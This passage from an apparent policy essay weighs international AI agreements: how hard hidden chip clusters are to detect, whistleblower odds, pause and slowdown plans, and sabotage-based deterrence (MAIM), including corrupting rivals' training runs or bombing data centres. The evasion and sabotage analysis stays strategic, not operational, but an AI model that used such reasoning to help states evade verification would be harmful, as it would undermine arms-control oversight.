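| 100,000 | 140 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Low, except in the first year or two |
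| 1,000,000 | 1.4 GW | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | Very low |

The last column is a judgement. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary office building. Ten thousand would need as much power as a medium-sized factory, which a government could supply without attracting attention. A hundred thousand might go missing while officials were still counting the chips sold before the agreement, but someone would have to bring them together, cool them and replace the ones that broke. A million would need as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

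Whistleblowers might not improve these odds much in a closed country. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme gives a very crude estimate. If it employed 30,000 people for 15 years before a defector revealed its scale in 1989, the West got one decisive informant from 450,000 person-years of work. A secret AI team of 500 people would do 1,000 person-years of work in two years, so at that rate the chance of such an informant is about 0.2%. This is only one case, and other secret projects have leaked badly. Soviet spies were sending home details of the American atomic bomb before its first test. Washington would also learn less from interviews than Beijing would, because employees of American AI companies already criticise their employers in public, which is much riskier in China.

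Intelligence agencies sometimes find hidden sites. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. But a government may be unable to prove a violation without revealing how it found out.

A country that hid 10,000 chips could therefore train a model in a year with more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. That would be a serious gap in any ban on today's capabilities, but a much smaller problem for an agreement meant to prevent either side from racing far ahead, because 10,000 H100s are less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power. Companies use most of their compute on experiments, so a country relying on those hidden chips would make slow progress unless its researchers, human or AI, found far more efficient methods. That possibility is why Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development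 before AI can automate AI research. Once it can, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### Slowing down together without stopping

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development than halt it completely. Its Plan A would use an international deal to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Lifland presents Plan A and MIRI's proposal, which he calls Plan S, as alternative deals the United States could try to negotiate.

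Gradual development would let people benefit from better models and let researchers study each one before building the next. Beijing and investors would also be more likely to accept it than a halt. But it would be harder to inspect. Any large training run would violate a halt, while inspectors under Plan A would have to tell permitted progress from forbidden progress, using tests that both governments accept. And if MIRI is right that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, even a slow developer could build a dangerous model unexpectedly.

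Two law professors have proposed something closer to an arms-control treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Such rules could cover an efficient model that a compute limit would miss. But auditors would have to look much further into companies than inspectors who count chips, and both governments would worry about theft.

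As in the simple model of the race, that holds only if leaders fear a disaster and are confident the other side will comply. Verification can give them that confidence, but it can't create fear of a disaster in a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. For example, the two governments might agree to stop large training runs for 60 days if either country's AI agents attack real networks again. They could negotiate this now, before they agree on how dangerous AI is, because a government that doubts the danger would expect never to have to pause. The main difficulty is that a government whose company caused the incident would have a strong reason to describe it as minor.

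Any deal also has to offer China something. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Brookings lists chip export controls, open-weight models and China's access to American models among the issues the dialogue has to address. These are probably the main things the two sides could trade.

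### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter each other from racing for dominance in AI without an agreement, because a state will try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If everyone expects this, nobody gains by racing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

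MAIM is attractive because it relies on self-interest and because large data centres are easy targets. But deterrence works best when both sides know what would provoke an attack. Faster AI research is much harder to detect than a nuclear launch, because a company can speed up its work by finding a better algorithm while its computers look the same from outside. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Its rival could also make an attack harder by spreading computers over many sites or putting them underground. An attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers.

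*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes the risk of preventive attack seriously even if AI never brings decisive military power, because a rival might attack out of fear that it will. The paper suggests that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Verification would also help here, because such a promise is hard to believe from a country whose laboratories nobody can inspect.

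Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. MIRI's proposal would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project after other pressure had failed. Agreed limits and inspectors' reports would give governments at least some basis for deciding which projects were dangerous.

### Is a pause infeasible?

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Coordination with China is the last of three steps in his plan for slowing down. He wrote in September that governments should attempt it "to the extent this is possible" while America keeps its export controls. Most of the slowing would come from rules for American companies.

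Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research first, negotiate during the pause, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

Amodei's own numbers support part of this reply. He wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but in April Bessent put America's lead at three to six months. If America alone slowed down for a year or two, China would probably catch up and pull ahead. Weaker American models to copy and tighter export controls might slow Chinese companies too, but probably not by enough to make up the whole difference.

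Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is also an argument against pausing alone. If both countries paused and each could check on the other, China would not reach powerful AI first. To reject a joint pause on these grounds, Amodei would have to show that China could cheat enough to matter. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips probably wouldn't be enough, at least for the first few years of the pause.

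Even his case for slowing down now gives some support to a pause. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers could do years of useful work without building stronger ones. He could fairly answer that some problems appear only in stronger models.

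Amodei is right about present politics, though. Trump rejects global rules and Xi has not proposed a slowdown. Pausing first is also risky, because Chinese developers would be catching up during the talks, which would give Beijing a reason to prolong them. Negotiations on the missile treaty took six years, including a Soviet walkout. Washington could reduce the risk by announcing a pause of a month or two and extending it only if China matched it. OpenAI's two pauses suggest that a leading developer can withstand one that short.

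### Would a global halt give governments too much power?

To enforce a halt, officials would have to track every large group of chips, approve training runs and monitor thousands of scientists. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to silence researchers it disliked or to decide who may use AI at all. Other governments could misuse these powers too. A joint council of the United States and China might be reluctant to give up control of such an important technology, and each country could be tempted to exempt its own military laboratories.

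Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse. If someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control it. They argue that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit abuse.

The comparison with superintelligence is persuasive only to people who expect it soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting much more surveillance now to avoid a concentration of power that might never happen. Some parts of the agreement also threaten liberty much more than others. Counting data-centre chips and limiting the speed of their cables would affect a few thousand companies at most, and neither requires anyone to read customers' conversations. Restrictions on research are far more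 dangerous, since they give officials power over what scientists may study and publish. A first agreement could leave them out and still prevent the largest training runs, although better algorithms would then weaken its limits faster.
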